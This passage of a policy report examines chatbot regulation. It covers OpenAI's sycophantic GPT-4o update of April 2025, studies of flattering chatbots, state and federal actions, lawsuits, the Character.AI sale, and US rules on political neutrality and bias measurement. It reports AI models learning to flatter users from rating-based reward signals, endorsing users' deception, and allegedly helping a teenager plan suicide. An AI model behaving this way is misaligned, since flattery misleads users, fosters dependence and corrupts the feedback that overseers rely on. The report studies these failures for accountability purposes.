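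| Answer | Other signals | User ratings | Total at *w* = 0 | Total at *w* = 25% | Total at *w* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congratulates her | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Asks about savings | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The congratulatory answer scores higher than the sensible one once *w*, the weight on user approval, passes about 43%. Suppose two separate changes each add 25 points to *w*. An engineer who tests either change alone sees the sensible answer score higher, but with both in place the model learns to congratulate the user.

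Something like this seems to have happened at OpenAI, which had combined several changes, including the new signal, better use of ChatGPT's memory of its users, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

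In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help if people come to regret being flattered, but someone who has grown dependent on a chatbot may stay satisfied with it for a long time.

### Why the tests missed it, and how OpenAI undid it

OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release an update measured it. Results from the automated tests and a small user trial looked good. The trial relied on thumbs-up marks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. It was unlikely to catch the problem because it judged the model partly by the same ratings that had trained the model to flatter.

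Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and by Sunday it could see problems in the model's behavior. Late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. It could repair the problem quickly because it still had the old version.

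OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before every release and to let concerns about a model's personality block a launch even when its metrics are good. Both promises address what went wrong, but outsiders cannot see the tests or the launch decisions, so they have to judge the promises by how the next model behaves.

### What users like and what serves them

A thumbs-up records what a person thinks of an answer in the moment. Flattery can make that opinion diverge from the person's interests, and *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested by how much. In one of its experiments, people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. On seven-point scales, those whose chatbot took their side ended up 1.03 points more convinced that they were right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship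 than the others.

The effects were larger in an experiment with imagined conflicts, at 2.12 and 1.43 points. Participants also rated the flattering answers 0.62 points higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more, and were 0.76 points more inclined to use it again. A company that trained on these ratings would reward the answers that made people less likely to apologise.

The same experiment varied whether the chatbot wrote in a humanlike manner. When it did, flattery raised people's wish to return by only about 0.2 points. Flattery worked at least as well when it didn't, which is a problem for rules that rely on reminding people that they are talking to a machine. But the study measured intentions after a single exchange, so it can't show whether people later neglected their friends or became dependent over months.

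The study also compared 11 leading models from 2025 and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human respondents did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to less than 6% of prompts designed to draw out flattery, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. Both results are weak evidence about the chatbots of late 2026, because companies have since replaced most of these models and OpenAI chose and graded its own test.

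One objection to regulating flattery is that adults should be free to choose what kind of chatbot they talk to. Someone who has just lost a parent may want comfort and no advice, and officials should not decide how warm a chatbot can be. This is a good objection to rules about a chatbot's tone, but a weaker one to rules about its judgements, because a person who asks whether they were in the wrong usually wants to know.

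An auditor could test a chatbot for flattery by describing an argument between two flatmates twice, once as each of them would tell it, and asking each time who is in the right. A chatbot that sides with the teller both times is flattering at least one of them, and the auditor can conclude this without deciding who is right. Anyone with an account could run the test after every update, though it would not detect emotional dependence.

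### Letters from the attorneys general

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, were the first U.S. officials to press chatbot companies on these harms as a group. On August 25, 2025, 44 of them wrote to the industry about sexual and manipulative conversations with children. They asked companies to treat children as a parent would, an uncontroversial standard that is hard to check. The National Association of Attorneys General acknowledged that the letter proposed no specific enforcement.

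On December 9, dozens of attorneys general sent a second, much more precise letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta, Google and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They explained that training on human feedback, particularly thumbs-up data, can teach a model to match users' beliefs at the expense of the truth. Their definition of sycophancy uses phrases that appear in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* of July 2025 and in OpenAI's own account of the April update, which had given critics a description of the fault and its cause.

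The letter listed 16 safeguards and asked for a commitment by January 16, 2026. Several would give outsiders something to inspect:

- tests for sycophancy before release, with published results
- independent audits that state and federal regulators could review
- freedom for academics to test models before release and publish without the company's approval
- a public log of incidents, with the specific changes made to training data and fine-tuning
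- direct notice to users who had received harmful answers

If these rules had been in force in April 2025, OpenAI would have had to tell people that ChatGPT's recent encouragement was unreliable. That notice might have helped someone who had quit a job on ChatGPT's advice.

But the letter set no threshold for excessive flattery. It also defined a delusional output as anything false or likely to mislead, which would include a wrong train time. The letter was not an order, although it warned that companies that ignored it might break existing laws on defective products and deceptive practices. The companies were to reply by email to four state lawyers, so the public could not know what each company had agreed to.

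### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

California and Delaware had more leverage. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to restructure its business, and their attorneys general supervise it as a charity. On September 5, 2025, days after meeting OpenAI's lawyers, they told the company they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety for children and teenagers, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. They argued that OpenAI's charitable mission already required it to deploy AI safely, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025).

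The two states let the restructuring go ahead in late October in return for commitments. Only one sentence in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) concerns young users. It commits OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", which the company could do by carrying on as before.

The other commitments mostly concern who makes decisions. On safety and security issues, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists largely the same terms.

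California can check on OpenAI through an annual public report and quarterly meetings with senior staff, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. That is better access than most regulators have, but the terms contain no measure of flattery, dependence or crisis responses, so a court would have little to hold OpenAI to. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) also questioned whether the nonprofit would be independent enough to restrain the business.

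A year later the evidence was mixed. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that considers the restructuring a loss for the public, cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. The reasons are not public. The coalition found no sign that the committee had its own staff. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI had yet to name the second director who was to sit only on the nonprofit's board.

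OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a matter of "safety and security", so it is unclear whether the committee could stop another flattering update. In April 2025 the company's reviewers did not treat personality as a reason to block a launch. If the committee takes the same view, its power to halt releases will not cover flattery.

### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

On September 11, 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they run chatbots that act as companions. It issued the orders under its power to gather information for a study, which it can use without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

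The FTC asked the companies how they test for harm before and after release, how they enforce age limits, and what they do with users' conversations. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Launches Inquiry Into AI Chatbots Acting as Companions* lists first the question of how they make money from users' interactions. This question is central because a company that earns more when people stay longer has a reason to tolerate flattery. A good answer would include internal tests showing how usage changed when a model became less agreeable.

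The orders required the companies to answer questions, but not to change anything. As of December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have published its findings, so the public cannot yet use the inquiry to compare the companies. In October 2026 the agency reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic a different type of demand, which it uses to investigate possible violations. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy.

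### California's law on companion chatbots

California's governor signed *SB 243* on October 13, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, which probably includes ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is artificial. The operator must also have and publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service.

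Operators have extra duties toward minors. According to Bass, Berry & Sims, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it is an AI and suggest a break. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) adds that operators must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

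An inspector could check the reminders in an afternoon with an account registered to a 15-year-old. But the law firm ZwillGen points out that these duties apply only when the operator "knows" a user is a minor, and the law firm Epstein Becker Green notes that the law does not tell operators how to find out. A company that looks carefully for teenagers therefore takes on duties that a competitor avoids by checking less carefully.

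SB 243 does not regulate flattery. According to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version would have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement. Another of the Legislature's analyses shows that the bill once required regular independent audits and annual counts of how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. The final law contains none of these provisions.

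From July 2027, operators must instead report how many crisis referrals they issued and describe their protocols, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will post the data. The number of referrals is a poor measure because it rises when the chatbot gets better at noticing distress, but also when more users are in distress or the company gains customers. It also leaves out conversations in which the chatbot should have made a referral but did not. The discarded count of times the chatbot raised suicide would have revealed at least one kind of failure.

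ZwillGen reads the law's requirement for "evidence-based methods" of measuring suicidal thoughts as ruling out simple keyword filters, which could push companies towards better detection. Private lawsuits may be the strongest check. A person injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one, and a court can compel the company to produce logs that a state office never sees.

### Which changes regulators caused

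The main changes at OpenAI and Character.AI came within six months of one another, when lawsuits, news reports and official letters were arriving together.

| Date | Outside pressure | Company's change |
|---|---|---|
| August 25–26, 2025 | First attorneys general's letter; Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | OpenAI announces parental controls and better crisis responses |
| September 5–16 | California and Delaware's warning; FTC orders | OpenAI announces software to predict users' ages |
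| October | SB 243 signed; restructuring terms agreed | OpenAI reports improved crisis responses; Character.AI announces a ban on open-ended chat for under-18s |
| November 25 | | Character.AI's ban takes full effect |
| December 9 to January 20, 2026 | Second attorneys general's letter; SB 243 takes effect | OpenAI begins using age prediction widely |
| February 13 | Lawsuits over GPT-4o pending | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

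The lawsuit is the best explanation for the parental controls. Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued on August 26, according to 860 AM The Answer's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*. They alleged that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI announced its plans for the controls the day they sued. The attorneys general had sent their first letter only a day earlier, and it concerned the whole industry. Raine died two weeks before the update that made ChatGPT more flattering, so reversing that update could not have fixed whatever went wrong in his conversations.

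Regulators have a better claim to credit for OpenAI's age prediction. OpenAI announced it after the warning from California and Delaware, in the same month that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports Bonta's remark that OpenAI had an incentive beyond users' safety, because he was reviewing its restructuring. But the Raine lawsuit was still in the news, and Raine's father testified in the US Senate on the day of the announcement. The officials probably sped up a change that the lawsuit had already made likely.

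Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, some of them posing as therapists. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, and other families later sued too. When Character.AI announced a year later that it would ban teenagers from these chats, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. The company had reason not to mention the lawsuits, so its statement is evidence that regulators influenced the decision, but not that they were the main influence. No law required the ban, and SB 243, then two weeks old, would have let teenagers keep chatting with a reminder every three hours.

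### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that, in a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.15%, possibly including some of the same people, showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI claimed 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to about 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

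Even a small flaw matters at this scale. If the chatbot mishandled one in ten of the suicidal conversations, it would fail roughly 120,000 people a week. The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused any of these problems, since many people in distress would turn to whatever was at hand.

OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 handled such conversations better than the version released that August. In the company's automated tests, which used deliberately difficult conversations, the share of answers that met its standards rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance.

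Clinicians recruited by OpenAI found a smaller improvement. They graded more than 1,800 answers and found 39 to 52% fewer undesirable ones than with GPT-4o, depending on the subject. For emotional reliance the reduction was 42%, so more than half of the undesirable answers remained. Two clinicians grading the same answer agreed 71 to 77% of the time. The two sets of results use different samples and different older models, so they can't be compared directly, but the clinicians' grades deserve more trust because people trained in the subject read the answers.

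OpenAI wrote the standards, chose the conversations, recruited the clinicians and published the results. Neither the restructuring terms nor SB 243 requires OpenAI to let anyone else repeat the test. A regulator could ask for the test conversations and have its own clinicians grade new answers. This would take a few weeks and a modest budget.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, without warning. Many users objected immediately, and some described it as losing a friend or partner. The company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Altman wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technologies, and that removing old models so suddenly had been a mistake.

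A week after launching GPT-5, OpenAI also made it warmer because users had found it too formal. The company said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy. Even if that is right, the episode shows how a company that makes its chatbot less flattering comes under commercial pressure to bring some of the flattery back, since disappointed users also give thumbs-down ratings.

When OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. People on the free plan could no longer choose it, so this figure understates how many users were attached to it. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is probably several hundred thousand people. Thousands protested again.

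Their protests are evidence that people come to depend on a product's character as well as its usefulness, a form of the entrenchment that Collingridge described. They are weaker evidence of harm, since some users simply preferred GPT-4o for creative writing and others said it had helped them through illness or loneliness. A regulator who orders a company to withdraw a model for being too agreeable would hurt some of the people the order is meant to protect. Giving users longer notice and a way to keep their conversations would cost the company little.

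### The lawsuits of 2026

By 2026 the attorneys general had moved from letters to lawsuits. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June. *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026) suggests that other plaintiffs may use the case as a model and that lawmakers may learn from it which behaviour to prohibit. On October 14, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits seeking penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

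Zweifel-Keegan, in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, explains that Arizona accuses OpenAI in a legal claim of hiding its use of manipulative design ("dark patterns"), including sycophancy and a humanlike manner that foster dependence. Montana relies on a privacy law that forbids design features that significantly prolong a minor's use of a service without consent. That rule resembles the ban on addictive reward systems that California dropped from SB 243.

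OpenAI's account of the April update could help either side in Arizona. It shows that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and that the company still released the update without testing for it. But OpenAI published the account within a week of the rollback, which makes it harder to argue that the company hid the problem afterwards. If the account hurts OpenAI in court, other companies will have a reason to explain less, much as New York employers have a reason not to post a poor audit.

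The states also want OpenAI to delete data, and some of the injunctions they seek could halt its testing of advanced models until it adopts specific safeguards. None of the nine cases appears to have reached judgment by early December 2026. Because each state sued in its own courts, OpenAI could face conflicting orders about a product it runs nationwide.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, which banned open-ended chat for minors, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and put its business up for sale (Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026)). Two days later, 40 attorneys general warned the court that the company's restrictions on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)).

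Forty attorneys general proposed nine conditions for any sale of Character.AI. Rijo found none of the nine in the draft contract for bidders (*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. The platform held the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026).

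On December 2 the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder, with an offer of more than $32 million for the platform, its brand and its AI models. The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of under-18s, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). This meets one of the states' main concerns, whether or not their objection led to it. The announcement also says the buyer is committed to high safety standards, but it does not mention the ban on open-ended chat for minors.

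The models are a separate problem, because Character.AI trains them on users' conversations. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that leaving the teenagers' chats out of the sale does not remove what the models learned from them. It is unknown whether the training data included Setzer's conversations. The states have asked the court to exclude from the sale any models trained on sensitive data. They cite FTC orders that required the weight-loss company WW and the photo app Everalbum to destroy models built on improperly obtained data.

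This request is more practical than it would be for most chatbots because, according to the states' filings, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. An expert could use those records to check which models are affected. However, a buyer may not want a chatbot platform without its models, and adult users could lose characters they have talked to for years. The judge is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8 and could make the age limit a condition of approving it.

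## Political neutrality of chatbots in the United States

On July 23, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. A year later, the FTC proposed treating hidden political steering by chatbots as consumer deception. The order binds only companies that want to sell to the government, but the FTC's proposal could apply to any chatbot sold to Americans.

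### What the government will buy

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) sets two conditions. A model must be "truth-seeking", which means it must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It must also be ideologically neutral, which means it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

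That exception changes the rule a good deal, because it lets a company sell the government a model that produces opinionated answers as long as the company is open about this. The company can show its openness by disclosing the system prompt, its specifications for the model or its test results.

One of the order's examples is a model, evidently Google's Gemini, that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures. Google had stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people in February 2024, within weeks of launching the feature and 17 months before the order, because users were mocking the results.

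The truthfulness and neutrality conditions can conflict. The order's description of DEI includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Suppose an analyst at the Labor Department asks a chatbot why employers in paired tests call back fewer applicants with Black-sounding names. A truthful summary of the research would have to discuss discrimination, and probably unconscious bias as one proposed explanation. The vendor might worry that this answer fails the neutrality condition, but training the model to avoid the concept would fail the truthfulness condition.

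The government's budget office turned the order into purchasing rules that December, in memo M-26-04. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the order's definition of neutrality but omits the words "such as DEI". The omission makes the rule sound more even-handed, though the order still contains those words.

Every vendor of a language model must give the agency four things: a policy on acceptable use, a summary of how the model works and what its known risks are, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance, for instance because the public will use the chatbot, may also ask for:

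- the system prompt, especially its instructions for questions where information is incomplete or open to interpretation
- the kinds of answer that filters block
- training steps that affect factual accuracy, and any training done abroad
- changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government
- the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics

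Where possible, agencies should avoid demanding a model's weights. They should make the relevant terms a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor then pays the cost of removing the system. This gives the government a strong remedy, but M-26-04 sets no score that a model must reach, so an agency and a vendor could disagree about whether there was a violation.

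The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. It also exempts models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences. Agencies have to add the new terms to existing contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. Two weeks later, Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is hard to rebut, since a vendor picks the questions and the grader and then reports its own scores. No agency appears to have published a vendor's bias results or announced that it ended a contract because a model broke the two principles.

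In February 2026, Trump made the most drastic purchasing decision of the period when he ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a dispute over the limits that the company's terms of service placed on military use. He also called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", but the order does not seem to have been based on any measurement of Claude's answers. The US government is a large enough buyer to put pressure on a company without testing its product.

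### The FTC's argument

In December 2025 Trump directed the FTC to explain how consumer protection law applies to state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. In response, the FTC released its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal on July 1. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* notes that the agency's earlier AI cases mostly concerned false claims about what a product could do. The proposal instead applies consumer protection law to the goals a company designed its product to pursue.

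PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) sets out the reasoning in detail. It amounts to five steps:

1. AI companies tell consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best answer that technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers reasonably believe this and rely on it, including for medical, financial and personal questions.
3. A company that secretly trains its system to put another objective ahead of accuracy defeats that expectation.
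4. The difference is material, meaning that it could affect what consumers decide to do.
5. The company has therefore deceived them, which Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids.

As evidence of what companies promise, the FTC cites marketing that calls Claude "safe, accurate, and secure" and Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion". To show that consumers rely on AI answers, it cites a Forbes column reporting that over 90% of users do not check them further. Its main example of secret steering is a developer that trains a model to correct what the developer considers "historical injustices" in the facts.

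The theory does not cover ordinary mistakes, because a model that invents a date through technical weakness is still designed to answer correctly. A company cannot defend itself by showing that it had a good motive. It can pursue other objectives if it tells users clearly, but a sentence in the terms of service would not be enough. The further the product departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice has to be.

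### Colorado's revised law

The FTC named Colorado's original AI Act of 2024 as a state law that it thinks could force companies into this kind of deception. The act would have required companies to take care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions. Musk's xAI sued to block it in April 2026, the US Justice Department joined the suit, and on April 27 a federal court temporarily stopped the state from enforcing it. In May the legislature repealed the act and replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to PPC Land, the court's order also covers laws that amend the act, so Colorado may not be able to enforce the replacement immediately.

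According to the FTC, a state ban on algorithmic discrimination could lead a developer to distort accurate outputs to even out results across groups. If the developer did not disclose this and still advertised accuracy, it would deceive consumers, even though it was only obeying the state. The FTC (2026) concludes that federal law overrides such a law "to the extent it conflicts". *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had already repealed the regulations at the centre of the dispute. The FTC acknowledged the revision in a footnote but said the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

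The agency has a point about accuracy in at least some cases. In the hiring example at the start of this report, with 200 applicants and equal error rates, the tool classified 160 people correctly, or 80%. After the employer equalised the selection rates, it classified 154 correctly, or 77%. But if prejudiced ratings decided who counted as able, the adjusted tool might be more accurate. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center similarly accuses the FTC of assuming that any attempt to correct bias makes a system less accurate.

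The FTC's description also fits the new law poorly. The law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. It excludes systems not intended for such uses, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot's answers on immigration. Developers must supply documentation, and companies using the tools must notify the people affected. If a tool discriminates, the law divides the blame between its developer and the company using it under existing state rules. A vendor that adjusted its hiring tool for Colorado could tell the employer, and the documentation requirement makes this more likely.

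### The objections, and how far they reach

*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) presents the most complete argument against the proposal. The three digital rights groups argue that there is no unaltered, purely factual model for a company to distort, because post-training requires people to choose which answers are better. They argue that the First Amendment protects those choices, much as it protects an editor's. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression.

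They ask readers to imagine the same policy applied to newspapers, with an agency announcing that newspapers have promised to report the truth and that any paper with an undisclosed ideology must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. Few Americans would accept that as consumer protection.

The best reply is that the First Amendment does not protect fraud. Bilal Sayyed, a former FTC official, criticises much of the proposal but agrees that ordinary deception law applies when a company makes a specific, checkable claim about its AI without evidence for it (Sayyed 2026, *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*). A newspaper that sold "unedited transcripts" of speeches and secretly edited them could not use its editorial freedom as a defence. *Moody* also left open how far the Constitution protects the training of AI models. The newspaper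 comparison is therefore an argument against a general duty to be accurate, but not against a case over a particular false promise.

However, the FTC has identified few specific promises. Sayyed regards slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" as puffery, the vague boasting that the law expects consumers to discount. The figure of over 90% suggests that people rely on chatbots, but it doesn't show what they believe about how companies train them. They may well expect a mixture of accuracy, politeness and safety, and the FTC concedes that pursuing several objectives will often match what consumers expect. The agency cites no survey of those expectations. According to BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and Sayyed traces the claim that companies really do what the FTC describes to a single news report about one employee's remarks.

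The FTC could fix this weakness by surveying users, or by ordering companies to explain their training objectives, as it did with companion chatbots in 2025. It seems plausible that many people would care if a chatbot was pursuing a political aim, but the FTC should have evidence for this, since it requires advertisers to back up their claims.

Another objection is that the proposal applies its principle selectively. Its examples of improper aims include "equity" and "left-wing ideology", but it exempts refusals made for cybersecurity and some other safety reasons. Sayyed observes that a user whose request triggers an undisclosed safety rule has also been steered away from what they wanted. Flattery would be an even better test of the FTC's commitment to its principle, because a company that rewards flattery in training puts another objective ahead of accuracy without any political aim.

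The three groups also fear selective enforcement. They note that the FTC has taken no action against xAI over its changes to Grok, and contrast this with the administration's treatment of Anthropic. If xAI was already advertising Grok as truth-seeking in February 2025, the instruction that shielded Musk and Trump from criticism would be a far clearer example than the hypothetical ones. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), signed by eight other organisations, also urges the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that it reflects partisan priorities instead of findings about consumers.

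Even supporters of the proposal could stretch its central idea a long way. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national security think tank, wants it to cover hidden foreign influence. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) argues that chatbots draw heavily on state-controlled media because these outlets publish a lot and have no paywalls. FDD wants chatbots to label answers that rely on the media of hostile states. The label might help readers, but the problem is hard to describe as secret steering because nobody at the AI company decided to favour those outlets.

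The critics have the stronger argument about the FTC's authority. A policy statement tells the public how an agency reads the law and creates no new duties, so it cannot override a state law by itself. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF point out that the Federal Communications Commission tried to enforce an internet policy statement against the cable company Comcast in 2008, and an appeals court threw out the order two years later. Sayyed adds that, by the FTC's own reasoning, the claimed conflict with Colorado does not exist, because a company can follow the state law and disclose that it does. Even the critics accept the more modest point that obeying a state law does not excuse deceiving customers.

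The last main objection is vagueness. The FTC admits that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw", and an investigation is expensive even for a company that wins. A cautious company might therefore change its chatbot's politics to suit whoever runs the agency. A later administration could use the same theory against a model's answers on climate science or vaccines.

Deception law has always relied on general standards that courts apply case by case, so some vagueness is tolerable. Sayyed proposes limiting the theory to what can be verified, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it named or avoided data it was supposed to avoid. With that limit, the FTC could still act against a company that advertised a chatbot as free of political instructions and then gave it some, but it could not dictate how persuasive an essay on immigration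 should be.

Disclosure rules could be narrower as well. The Supreme Court allows the government to compel factual, uncontroversial statements from businesses more readily than statements of belief. A company might have a good case for refusing to announce that it had put ideology before accuracy, but it would have a weaker case for refusing to publish an existing system prompt. The three groups think a requirement to publish system prompts might survive in court, and they cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency about them. But a published prompt would not reveal leanings that come from training.

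The FTC took comments until July 31, 2026. It does not appear to have adopted a final version or brought a case on this theory by early December.

### Three ways to measure a political lean

Whichever law applies, someone has to show that a chatbot leans left or right. The oldest method is to give it a political questionnaire written for people. The chatbot agrees or disagrees with statements such as "The government should admit fewer immigrants", and its answers are scored on a scale from left to right.

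In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots and found that most scored left of centre. Base models, which had not yet gone through post-training, scored close to the middle, but their answers were often too incoherent to mean much. The method is cheap and easy to repeat, but hardly anyone uses a chatbot this way. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, found that models gave substantially different answers when they could reply freely instead of having to pick an option. Small changes in wording could also change the results.

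A second approach is to ask the public. In May 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall published *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, an independent study in which 10,007 Americans gave more than 180,000 ratings of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Respondents saw a left-wing slant in nearly all the models. Democrats saw it too, but less strongly than Republicans. Respondents perceived about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, users found the answers more balanced, and Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models.

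When raters from both parties agree that a chatbot is biased, that is good evidence of bias because it is hard to dismiss as one side's grievance. But ratings measure what people think of an answer, and a true answer can look biased to someone who believes otherwise. For example, Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election, but the White House maintains that it was rigged. A chatbot that gave a compromise answer to please both groups of raters would be less truthful, which the purchasing order forbids.

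The AI companies have preferred to compare a chatbot's answers to prompts from different sides. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, from October 2025, used about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, running from a charged liberal question through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. A language model then graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
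- amplifying the user's political anger
- stating political opinions as the chatbot's own
- covering one side more fully when the question invited several
- refusing to discuss a political topic without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Charged liberal prompts produced more bias than charged conservative ones. The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed any sign of political bias. That share is small partly because most conversations aren't about politics. OpenAI was handling about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025, so 0.01% would be 250,000 answers a day.

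Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, published in November 2025, tested models with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair asked for the same kind of work, such as an essay or an analysis, from opposing political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused. The scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

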